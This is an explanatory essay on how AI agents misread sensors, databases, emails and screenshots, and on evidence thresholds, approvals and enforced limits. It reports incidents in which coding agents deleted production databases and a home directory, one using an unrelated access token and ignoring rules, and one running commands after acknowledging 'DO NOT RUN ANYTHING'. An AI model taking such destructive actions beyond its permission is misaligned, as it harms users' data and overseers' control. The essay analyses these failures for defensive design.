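# AI agents that act on screenshots, sensor data, database results and emails: how their information goes wrong and how to check it

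## What an agent reads in place of the world

A language model is a program that reads text, and in many current versions images, and replies with text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling software tools and choosing its next step based on what they return. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's input, runs the tools and keeps the loop going without a person at each turn. Xu's survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of agents that repair software, operate websites and carry out company procedures. Engineers have also begun to connect agents to factory machines. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) does this through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving language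 models tools.

None of these agents has direct access to the thing it acts on. For example, an agent may have to decide whether a storage tank has room for a delivery. The harness gives the model the request and a list of tools. The model writes a call to one of them, such as a function that looks up the level in tank 4. The harness runs the function, which returns a line of text called the tool result. The harness adds that line to the context, which is the text and images the model has available when it chooses the next step, including all earlier tool results that the harness still keeps. The model then reads the context and writes either another call or a final answer.

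*When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of agent errors, puts the loop into a formula:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t})$$

An agent draws its next action, $a_{t+1}$, from a probability distribution $\pi$, called its policy. The policy depends only on the goal $g$ and the trace $\tau_{\leq t}$, the ordered record of what the agent has done and received up to step $t$. A tank's actual level can affect the action only through this record. If a full tank and a half-empty one produce the same trace, an agent with the same goal will draw its next action from the same distribution in both cases.

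Decision theory's standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the world has a true state, but the decision-maker receives only partial observations of it and has to act on a belief about the rest. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes language model agents in these terms. Agents usually don't store the belief separately, though, where an engineer could inspect it. They keep a growing text log of past actions and observations, and *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that no amount of reasoning over such a log recovers what a proper statistical update would give. The paper proposes its own remedy, so it has an interest in this claim, but its description of the log fits most agents now in use.

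A signal is anything the agent reads as information about the world, such as a screenshot, a sensor value, a database row, a tool's reply or a message. A translation is a step that turns a state of the world into a signal, such as measuring, converting units, querying, photographing a screen or summarising. Whoever designs the translations decides what the agent can tell apart. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) points out that two software interfaces to the same system may make different distinctions visible to the same agent. If an interface returns 0 both for an empty tank and for a dead sensor, no model that relies on it can tell the two cases apart.

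Much of the information agents lack is about the world. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) analysed 19,022 step-level events from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use company databases to serve simulated customers. It found that 89.1% of the missing information concerned the world and 10.9% the user. The benchmark relies heavily on lookups, so the share will differ elsewhere, but in such work asking the user seldom supplies the missing information.

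### The level in a tank

In an invented plant, Tank 4 has a capacity of 120 cubic metres. At 14:00 it is 76.6% full, which leaves room for 28.1 cubic metres, and a lorry carrying 25 cubic metres is on its way. The plant's parts are standard. *Smart Manufacturing* (2025) describes a steel plant in which sensors feed programmable logic controllers (rugged industrial computers). The controllers supply named values to a server that follows OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial automation. Updates then go to a message broker, from which other programs can take them.

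A pressure sensor at the bottom of a tank measures the weight of the liquid above it. The level calculated from that weight is correct only if the assumed density is. If the tank now holds a liquid 10% less dense than the one the technician calibrated for, the calculated level will be 10% too low, and it will stay too low through every later step.

The sensor outputs an electric current, here 16.26 milliamperes on a scale where 4 means empty and 20 means full. The controller converts the current to 76.6, which now needs a unit. In the example in Beckhoff's *AnalogItemType*, a page of a controller manufacturer's manual, the engineer configures the unit for a variable named fillLevel as the code 20529, which stands for percent in the United Nations list of units that OPC UA uses. OPC Foundation's *5 Model*, from the body that publishes the OPC UA standard, strongly recommends that servers supply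 the unit but leaves it optional for the basic type of analogue value. Precision can also be lost at this stage, because under the standard a server should silently round any value more precise than it supports. If a server kept only whole tens, it would show 80, the free space would appear to be 24 cubic metres, and the agent would turn away a delivery that fits.

OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue* specifies that an OPC UA value comes with a status code for its quality (good, uncertain or bad) and two timestamps. The source timestamp comes from the origin of the data and should mark when the value last changed. The server timestamp marks when the server received the value or when the value was known to be accurate. In the standard's example, a device sent the value 1.234 three minutes ago and has checked it every half second since, so the server timestamp is always recent. Both timestamps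 are useful, but if a program passes on only one of them, labelled "time", an agent can't tell from the label which one it is reading.

The quality flag is even easier to lose. The standard requires programs to check this flag before they use a value. A bad value should arrive empty, which a program may notice even if it skips the check, but an uncertain value can arrive as an ordinary number, and only the flag shows that it isn't a good one. A server that does not support status information has to return "good". When the data is sent as JSON, a text format common in tools for language models, OPC Foundation's *5.4.2.18 DataValue* omits the flag whenever it is "good", so an uncertain value that has lost its flag looks the same as a good one.

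Next, the reading goes into a database. Suppose the table has columns for tank, level and time, and the program that fills it rounds the level to a whole number and records the time it wrote the row instead of the time of the measurement. The row now holds tank 4, level 77, time 14:05. The table has no columns for the unit, status or sensor identity, so no later query can retrieve them. The agent queries the table for the latest level in tank 4 and selects only the level column, so it receives 77 without a time.

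How those two digits reach the model depends on the format of the tool's reply. In *IndustriConnect*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built prototype tools that let AI assistants read and write plant equipment, and tested them on a simulated plant with a register for tank level. Each reply has four fields: success, data, error and meta. A programmer could put the unit and the time of measurement inside the data field, but the format has no dedicated field for either. The meta field records timings, but only for the call. In their local tests, the median for one common protocol was 1.4 milliseconds, which is how long the exchange took and doesn't show how old the measurement was.

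If the model reads the 77 in its context as a percentage, it calculates that 27.6 cubic metres are free, and the agent accepts the lorry. If it reads 77 as cubic metres, it calculates that 43 are free, and the agent might order 40. Even if the model gets the unit right, the delivery can still spill. Suppose another pump adds 6 cubic metres between 14:00 and the lorry's arrival. Only 22 then remain free, and the delivery spills 3. Apart from the rounding, the figure was correct when the sensor took it. Part of the delay is the age of the reading, and the rest is the execution gap, the time between the agent's decision and the moment the action takes effect.

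### Five kinds of failure

Failures along such a chain fall into five kinds, according to the point at which the agent's information and the world part company.

1. The signal is wrong at its source, as with the lighter liquid. The usual result is a silent error: a signal that is wrong but plausible, correctly formatted and free of any error message. An explicit failure, by contrast, is a tool result that says openly that the call failed. Tools can handle explicit failures very well and offer no protection against silent ones. Xavier and colleagues ran 210 trials with deliberate faults, such as a request for a register that does not exist, and their tools returned a structured error every time. A level a tenth too low would have come back marked as a success. Tests of this type go by the name of fault injection; for an agent, it means that the tester puts known errors into its signals on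 purpose to see what it does.

2. The model misreads a correct signal. It takes percent for cubic metres, or the row for tank 14 for that of tank 4.

3. The signal is out of date. Stale data was right when a device or program produced it and no longer is. The pump that ran while the lorry was on the road made the 77 stale.

4. An early error feeds later steps. The 77 stays in the context, and the next order and the evening report both start from it. *World Model Science* (2026) measures a "local-global gap", which is positive when the agent's current action is valid taken by itself although its picture of the world is inaccurate. A supervisor who checks such an agent one step at a time may find every step in order. Fabrication, an answer or report that states as fact something false or unsupported by what the agent obtained, can spread in the same way, since the model's own sentences also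 remain in the context.

5. The action did not do what the agent believes. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) distinguishes the response channel, which is what the agent sees, from the effect channel, which is what happened on the server. A tool may return a success for a valve that never moved. The opposite also happens: a request times out after the supplier's server has received it, the agent tries again, and two lorries come. The obvious precaution is a read-back, a fresh look at the world after an action to see whether the intended change happened. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) gives its model a reading tool that can serve this purpose.

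Lin and colleagues also list five types, but sort them by the part of the agent at fault: reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation or communication. That suits a developer who wants to improve the agent. It has little room for the pressure sensor, because they treat these errors as largely the agent's own product. An agent with none of these faults would still overfill the tank if the sensor reading was wrong. For someone deciding whether to let an agent order the lorry, the source of the information matters as much as the quality of the model.

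### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Control room operators had the same problem long before language models. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened to relieve pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out because it tracked the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. The operators concluded from the light that the valve had closed, while cooling water kept escaping.

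The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the official inquiry, recommended a review of the equipment that informs operators and listed an "indication of the actual position of valves" among possible improvements. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes in its *three mile island incident summary 28 mar 79* and says that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". The light was one of several causes. The summary also mentions a backup system that was out of action because someone had not correctly reset a valve after a test, and vapour trapped in pipework, which blocked the cooling flow.

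The light correctly showed the command sent to the valve, but the operators took it to show the valve's position. An agent can misread the success field in a tool's reply in the same way. In the format of Xavier and colleagues, this field records whether the protocol action had the expected outcome, which for a write to a controller does not confirm that the valve moved. The accident also shows how one kind of failure can lead to another. Because the operators believed the valve was closed, they had less reason to look for a leak, and they did not recognise that the water around the core was falling.

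### What a language model changes

The operators of 1979 read instruments that each had one job. Conventional software is similarly restricted, so a program written to accept a number between 0 and 100 will reject a sentence. A language model reads every format. In Xu's description, one model maps instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs and memory to decisions. Much of the usefulness of agents comes from this, since the model can connect a bare 77 in a table with the line in a manual that gives the unit. But nothing rejects unsuitable input unless an engineer builds a check for it. In many agents, the harness does test a proposed action against a fixed format before running it. That test can confirm that the volume in an order is a number, but not that the level the order was based on was correct.

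Unlike older plant software, which did not take emails as input, an agent can use free text as evidence. An email that reads "tank 4 is nearly empty, send the lorry" enters the same context as the sensor value, and either may determine what the agent does.

Systems that combine several sources have traditionally used explicit weights, which an engineer sets or a program learns from data. If one level sensor has a typical error of 1 percentage point and another of 3, a standard rule weights each by one over the square of its error. The weights are then nine to one, and readings of 76.6% and 70% combine to 75.9%. Anyone can look up these weights, dispute them and change them. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) points out that with a language model, the weighting becomes an implicit product of training. Its opening example is a smartwatch whose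 motion data indicate walking while the wearer writes that he is sitting at his desk. In the paper's experiments on conflicts of this kind, models often followed the written claim even where the design gave the sensor priority. An engineer can add an instruction to trust the sensor, but the model weighs that instruction implicitly too, so its weight is just as hard to look up.

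## Setting how sure the agent must be before it acts

Nobody can look up the weights that a language model gives to its sources, so the standard of evidence has to sit outside the model, and it has to differ from action to action. An agent that needlessly reads the level in tank 4 a second time wastes a moment. If it opens the filling valve on a full tank, it causes a spill. The engineer's first task is therefore to list everything the agent can do, with the cost of doing it on false information and the means of undoing it. For the invented plant, the list might start like this:

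| Action | Cost if the information is false | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sensor again | A moment's delay | Nothing to undo |
| Draft an order for a person to send | A few wasted minutes | Yes, by discarding the draft |
| Send the order | An unneeded lorry, or two if the agent repeats the order after a timeout | Until the lorry leaves the depot |
| Open the filling valve | A spill | No |
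| Delete old level readings | A gap in the plant's records | Only from a backup kept elsewhere |

Whether a mistake can be undone depends on how the action is carried out as well as on the action itself. Until late April 2026, customers of Railway, a cloud hosting company, had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume if they had deleted it on the website. The same deletion sent through Railway's API, the interface for other software, was immediate and permanent. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, describes both methods. An undo period also helps only if someone notices the error before it ends. If the plant can cancel an order until Friday but nobody looks at the tank until Monday, the order is irreversible in practice.

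Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's customer traffic and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls. Nearly half of them came from software engineering, and Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones. At the average rate, a job of 100 calls would contain 0.8 irreversible ones, so long jobs may often include one. Even so, strict rules for irreversible actions would slow down only a small share of agents' actions.

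### The action threshold

Suppose that acting on a true signal gains $G$ and acting on a false one costs $L$, both compared with doing nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the signal is true, acting is worth $pG-(1-p)L$ on average, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Suppose an agent must decide whether to order an emergency delivery for tank 4, which may be running dry. If it is, the delivery saves the plant €5,000. If the tank is nearly full, the delivery causes a spill that costs €95,000. The threshold is 95/(95 + 5), or 0.95, so the agent should order only if it is more than 95% sure that the tank is running dry, and not if it is 90% sure.

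An engineer can lower the bar by reducing the loss from a mistake. If the driver always checks the tank before connecting the hose, a mistaken order leads to a wasted trip, which costs perhaps €5,000, and the bar falls to 0.5. The list includes the undo column because the agent can act on weaker evidence when a mistake is inexpensive to undo.

The formula gives the wrong threshold if the figures put into it are wrong. If the spill would actually cost €950,000, the required confidence is 0.995, and the tolerable error rate falls from one in 20 to about one in 190. The formula also works with averages, which suits a company that can absorb an occasional loss. If a single error could close the business, the average is a poor guide, and the agent should not be able to take the action at all.

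The probability that the information is correct is harder to estimate than the consequences of a mistake. When a model writes "I am 95% sure", the number means little until someone has compared many such statements with what turned out to be true. For a sensor or an alarm, the engineer can count how often it was right, using plant records or trials run before the agent can take real actions.

### One signal, two signals and two copies

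Suppose the tank is running dry on 10% of the occasions when the agent checks. A low-level alarm goes off on 95% of those occasions and, falsely, on 5% of the others. The alarm has just gone off. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the tank really is running dry is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.095}{0.140} \approx 0.68$$

In 1,000 checks, there would be 95 true alarms and 45 false ones, so the tank would be low in about 68% of alarms. The agent should compare that 68% with its bar of 0.95 before ordering, not the 95% in the alarm's specification. The specification gives the chance of an alarm when the tank is low, which is much higher than the chance that the tank is low when there is an alarm, because low tanks are rare.

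Now the agent consults a float switch, which works on a different physical principle and has the same error rates. If the switch also indicates a low tank, the calculation becomes

$$\frac{0.095 \times 0.95}{0.095 \times 0.95 + 0.045 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.09025}{0.0925} \approx 0.98$$

and the agent may order. If the switch disagrees, the two signals cancel and the probability returns to 10%.

The 98% holds only if the two signals are independent, which here means that, whatever the true level, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. An email from the control room that reads "tank 4 is nearly empty" isn't independent of the sensor if its writer took the level from that sensor. Neither is a database row that the sensor filled, or a screenshot of a dashboard that displays the row. An agent that has the sensor reading and all three of these still has only one piece of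 evidence, so the probability is still 68%.

Many real pairs of instruments lie between these extremes, and even a little dependence makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose that a fifth of the alarm's false readings have a cause that also fools the second instrument, such as a wrong density setting that both use. When the alarm is false, the second instrument is then also false 24% of the time instead of 5%, and the probability that two agreeing signals are right is only 89%. To keep that probability above 95% in this example, no more than about 6% of the alarm's false readings can have a shared cause. An engineer therefore has to trace each signal to its source and ask what could make both wrong at once.

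Software checks can also fail because they share a part with the thing they check. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clear away temporary files. The agent ran a new copy of itself to review the work. It then tested whether the script would recognise the home directory, where Guillemot kept his data, as something it must not delete. The test gave the right answer, but its own clean-up step then deleted the directory because the test and the clean-up used the same variable name. Guillemot got most of the data back from other sources. A second copy of a model is a weak reviewer for a similar reason, as it may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

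### Act, look again or ask

Ordering at once after a single alarm would lose the plant about €27,000 on average. Doing nothing counts as zero here, but the plant misses the saving whenever the tank really is low. If the agent reads the float switch and orders only when the switch confirms the alarm, the plant gains about €1,700 on average. The second reading is therefore worth taking as long as its cost, including any loss from the delay, stays below that amount, and reading a float switch costs far less.

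Sending a person to check the tank is worth up to €3,400 if that person is always right. A phone call to the control room is therefore well worth its cost, but calling out a contractor on a Sunday may not be. The check helps only if the person has access to something the agent lacks, so calling an operator who just looks at the same alarm adds nothing. If the uncertainty is about what the customer wants, a second sensor can't resolve it and the agent has to ask the customer.

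The agent should act when the probability is above the threshold and another check isn't worth the time and resources it would take. Below the threshold, it should check again if it can consult an independent source without too much delay or expense. It should ask a person if that person is the independent source or must take responsibility for the decision. If neither step is worthwhile, the agent should not act and should report why.

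### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for tests, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and writes that he had no idea it could delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds, with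 no confirmation step.

Abdelwahab confirms what happened on Railway's side. The request carried a valid token with access to the entire account, and the API carried out the deletion immediately, with no undo. These admissions are fairly good evidence because they go against Railway's commercial interest. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and concedes that customers could easily miss them.

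It is much less certain why the agent did it. When Crane asked, it replied with what he calls a confession, saying it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. The widely repeated explanation that the agent took the volume for a test resource rests on this reply. The reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model that is asked angrily about a disaster, with the record of events and its own rules in the context, can write a plausible apology whether or not the apology describes what produced the action. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* notes that such agents run on "the same obsequious LLMs as consumer chatbots". The reply is still useful for deciding what to look for in the session log, such as whether the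 agent queried the volume's environment before it sent the deletion.

Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. In his first post, Crane wrote that the company was running on a three-month-old backup with significant gaps, and The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* relied on that post. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover data from recent months. Later accounts describe a fuller recovery. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of hearing of the problem, which the executive confirmed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data. The reports of missing data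 probably reflect the first two days. The only evidence that the recovery was complete is still what the two companies have said.

Under the threshold rule, the deletion wasn't justified even if the agent's guess was probably right. The agent stood to repair a test environment but risked losing every current booking. If the loss was 10,000 times the gain, the agent needed to be more than 99.99% sure, and no guess from a name or a context can justify that much confidence. The agent could have looked up the volume's environment in seconds.

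Crane says Railway kept the backups on the volume they were meant to protect, so one deletion removed both. A copied signal has a similar weakness, because an error in the original also appears in the copy. Abdelwahab says Railway also held disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable on the website. If so, Crane too relied on a misleading signal when he concluded that the backups were gone.

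### The case of July 2026

Three months later, another agent mistook a live database for a disposable one. The best source, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), an entry in a public register of harm from AI systems, dates the event to 28 July. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure on its own. The agent used "migrate diff", a command in the database tool Prisma. The command takes the address of a "shadow" database, a scratch area that Prisma clears before using it. The agent entered the address of the live database instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

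Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news report, adds that the losses included nearly 130 records of software tools, as well as users and reviews. Prisma began to rebuild the tables from an outdated set of instructions, so two tables missing from that set disappeared. The agent then stopped, checked for damage and reported that it had destroyed the database. According to Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования*, the developer restored 96 pages and had no backup for another 21, which he later recreated. The site had almost no users. All of this appears to come from the developer's own Reddit posts, and no second party has confirmed it, whereas Railway did confirm the PocketOS incident.

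Still, the reported command explains the damage without reference to the agent's motives. A "diff" is normally a comparison that changes nothing, so an engineer who sorted commands by name might well have put this one among the harmless actions on the list. But one argument made it as destructive as a deletion. Engineers have to classify each command together with its arguments, and treat an address that the agent chose itself as a claim that still needs checking.

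### When a person has to approve

By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to them. Most of the requests may deserve approval, so the 93% alone does not prove that users are careless. A better test is how much more often they approve sound requests than unsound ones.

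The tank example shows how large the difference has to be. After one alarm, the odds that the tank is low are 19 to 9, and a bar of 0.95 requires odds of 19 to 1. The approver's yes therefore has to raise the odds ninefold, so someone who accepts every sound request would have to stop eight out of nine unsound ones. An approver who says yes 93% of the time regardless of the facts leaves the probability at 68%.

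An approver who sees only the agent's summary cannot check the evidence behind it. From the message "Tank 4 is low. Order 25 cubic metres?" a person can judge whether ordering makes sense for a low tank, but cannot tell whether the sensor is wrong. The harness should therefore include the original evidence in the request: the reading, its unit, its time and the name of the sensor, all fetched from the source without passing through the model. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the approver would need to see the hosting company's record of the volume's environment, because the agent's description of it as a staging volume would have encouraged them to approve the deletion.

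Anthropic took a similar approach when it built a model to approve actions in place of the user. The approver sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the approver did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the explanations and tool results. The complete system let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Because there were only 52 overeager cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

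In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The approver also cannot check for false signals, because it does not see tool results. It cannot tell whether the agent got a job's identifier from a query or made it up. It can judge whether the user authorised an order for tank 4, but not whether tank 4 is low.

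People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That approach is sensible for code edits, which a programmer can reverse, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the whole event lasted nine seconds.

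In the same study's customer traffic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic calls this an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were involved less often where the agent had more room to go wrong. An agent would make better use of the same attention by asking only before irreversible actions. At Anthropic's average rate of 0.8% for such actions, a person would get about eight requests per 1,000 calls, few enough to read carefully.

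### Instructions and enforced limits

PocketOS had written safety rules into its project's configuration, and Cursor supplied its own. In its reply to Crane, the agent quoted one of these rules, which forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that stores versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a Railway volume. A person would probably have understood the rule's purpose, but a model might not.

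Clearly worded instructions don't guarantee compliance either. Crane cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. He says a member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug in December 2025. In his words, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". An instruction is one part of the context and changes the probability of an action, whereas an access token without delete permission makes a deletion fail whatever the model has concluded.

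Railway enforced its remedy through its API, which now holds every deletion for 48 hours. This doesn't improve the agent's judgement, but it makes mistakes less harmful. Antipov lists other measures for databases: a separate test database, read-only access by default, and a confirmation before any command that changes the structure or deletes data. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, for instance by text message.

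An enforced limit works only on the routes it covers. Railway's 48-hour delay already applied on its website, but the agent used the API, which the delay didn't cover. A broad permission can also cancel many narrow limits. When a Claude Code user switches to the automatic approver, Anthropic removes any standing permission to run arbitrary scripts, because a script can do almost anything another rule forbids. The approver's standard rules also stop the agent from changing its own permission settings.

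Instructions remain useful for situations that no programmer foresaw, and for telling the agent when to look again or ask. But instructions and access rights don't establish that a signal is true. An agent that is allowed to open the valve on tank 4 can still open it when the tank is full. For the few actions that require strong evidence, the engineer can build that requirement into the tool. The valve tool would read the pressure sensor and the float switch when called, and open the valve only if both show enough room. The agent could then no longer fill the tank based on an email alone, though it could still ask for the wrong delivery.

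## Reading screenshots and choosing where to click

An engineer can build a check into the valve tool because the plant controls that tool. Much other software offers only a screen meant for people, such as a supplier's order page or an old stock program. An agent can use such software by taking screenshots and sending back mouse clicks and keystrokes. Each screenshot is converted in several steps, and each step can lose or shift something.

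### From the screen to the click

Suppose the agent has to press "Confirm" on the supplier's order page. The button is 24 pixels high on a 4K screen (3840 by 2160 pixels).

The harness first captures the screen, and the screenshot shows only what the capture method covers. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) points out that the operating system draws some drop-down menus, so a capture of the browser page leaves them out. The agent then seems to fail at a simple menu because the menu is missing from its screenshot.

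Next, the harness usually shrinks the picture, because models accept only a limited size. Claude's 4.6 generation accepts up to 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1.15 million pixels in total, and Opus 4.7 accepts up to 2,576 and 3.75 million. OpenAI's GPT models accept more, and OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends sending screenshots at their original size, up to 10.24 million pixels, which is enough for a 4K screen. But larger pictures cost more to process, and Anthropic suggests 1280 by 720 as a safe starting point for the 4.6 generation. At that size the picture has one ninth of the screen's pixels, and the Confirm button is 8 pixels high.

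The vision encoder, the part of the model that handles images, then cuts the picture into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers. In one common design the squares are 14 pixels wide. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on the 4K screen is only about 5 pixels wide in the shrunk picture. It fills about an eighth of one square, so that square's numbers also depend on whatever surrounds the checkbox.

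From these numbers and the instruction, the model chooses an element and writes its position as text, counted in pixels from the top left corner of the picture. The harness has to convert the position back to the real screen:

$$x_{\text{screen}} = x_{\text{picture}} \times \frac{3840}{1280} = 3\,x_{\text{picture}}$$

The vertical factor, 2160/720, is also 3, so any error in the picture is three times as large on the screen. If the model aims at the centre of the Confirm button and is 6 pixels too low in the picture, the click lands 18 pixels too low on the screen. The button's bottom edge is 12 pixels from its centre, so the click misses and may hit whatever is below it. The click hits the button only if the vertical error in the picture is at most 4 pixels. With a picture 2,576 pixels wide, the factor would be about 1.5, so the same 6-pixel error would put the click about 9 pixels too low,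 still on the button.

Ordinary bugs can also cause errors in the conversion. If the harness doesn't scale the coordinates back up, a click meant for (1920, 1500) lands at (640, 500), and the error grows with distance from the top left corner. If the harness shrinks the 4K screen to 1024 by 768, it needs a factor of 3.75 horizontally and 2.81 vertically, and using one factor for both will misplace clicks in one direction. On many Macs, a screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the mouse's coordinate system.

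Anthropic's service used to silently shrink screenshots that exceeded the limits, so the model worked from a smaller image than the harness assumed. Anthropic calls this mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. In the August 2026 version of the tool, documented in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the service instead rejects an oversized screenshot with an error, so a developer will notice the problem on the first attempt.

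The tool also lets the model ask for part of the screen at full resolution. This helps the model read small text and recognise small controls, but it must still give the click in the coordinates of the full screenshot, so the factor of 3 remains. Other systems take the click from the enlarged view. If that view shows a region of 960 by 540 screen pixels at a size of 1280 by 720, an error of 6 pixels in the view moves the click by only 4.5 pixels on the screen.

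### How often models find the right element

Researchers call this task GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. A typical test supplies a screenshot and an instruction, and counts a click as a hit if it falls inside a box drawn around the target. Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of screen. ScreenSpot-v2 uses ordinary phone, desktop and web screens. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 examples from 23 professional programs, and its screenshots average 3267 by 1727 pixels, according to *FocusUI* (2026). The model in *Seg2Click* (2026) hit 94.1% of targets on ScreenSpot-v2 but 55.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so a high score on ordinary screens does not mean an agent will do as well on professional software.

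Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Lens*, tested general-purpose models on ScreenSpot-Pro, first with a single look and then with their own method of looking closer. The figures are percentages of hits:

| Model | Text targets, one look | Icons, one look | All targets, one look | All targets, with GUI-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8 | 63.4 | 74.8 | 87.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8 | 38.9 | 57.4 | 82.3 |
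| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.3 | 9.3 | 26.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 10.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 69.5 |

Newer versions of the first two models are already on sale, so these figures are better evidence of the size of the effect than of the current limit. Image size may explain part of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, because the average screenshot here is too wide for Opus 4.7 to receive without shrinking. Small specialised models are also competitive. A model with about 4 billion parameters in *BiGrounder* (2026) reached 66.6% on the same benchmark.

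GUI-Lens first lists the text and controls that other programs detect on the screen, with their positions. The model then chooses a region to enlarge, and may do so several times before it proposes a click. The system marks the proposed point on the picture and asks the same model whether it is on the right control. Zooming probably accounts for much of the gain, but not all of it, because the method combines several aids. With another model, MiniMax-M3.1, enlarging the area around the first guess was enough to raise the score from 45.9% to 69.1%, and the full method reached 78.9%. If the first guess is bad, however, the enlarged picture can leave out the target. The final check is also weak, because the model is reviewing its own work.

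Zooming does not always help. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) found that it helped most on ScreenSpot-Pro and least on ScreenSpot-v2. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) reports that zooming into screenshots that are already coarse can lower accuracy. In Anthropic's internal tests, cutting every screenshot into fixed tiles or drawing a coordinate grid over it brought no consistent improvement.

These scores also cover only cases where the target is on the screen. Another benchmark, OSWorld-G, includes 54 examples in which the requested element is missing and the agent should refuse, but Fu and colleagues left them out. On a real order page, the Confirm button may not have loaded yet, and an agent that always clicks somewhere will then press something else.

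Even 87.9% accuracy means about one miss in eight on difficult screens. That is tolerable when a miss opens the wrong tab and the agent can look again, but not when the agent could click "Delete" instead of the "Archive" button next to it. For controls like these, the engineer can enlarge the display, have the agent use a keyboard shortcut, or avoid coordinates.

### Four errors and their traces in a log

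When an agent does the wrong thing on a screen, an engineer needs to know which step failed, so the log should keep the original screenshot, the shrunk copy, the model's text, and the coordinates before and after scaling. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that without screenshots and timestamps, it may be impossible to work out the cause afterwards.

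**The model misreads text or a digit.** Suppose the plant's dashboard shows tank 4 at 76.6% and the model reads 16.6%. The log shows every click in the right place and no tool errors. Someone can find the mistake only by comparing the number in the model's text with the original capture. A range check won't catch it, because 16.6% is a possible level, and the agent would conclude that there was room for 100 cubic metres instead of 28. Small type makes misreading more likely, since downscaling the screenshot can shrink a digit from 18 pixels high to 6. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends original resolution for screenshots and tiny labels. Where a number decides an action, the harness should fetch it from the database or the page's code instead.

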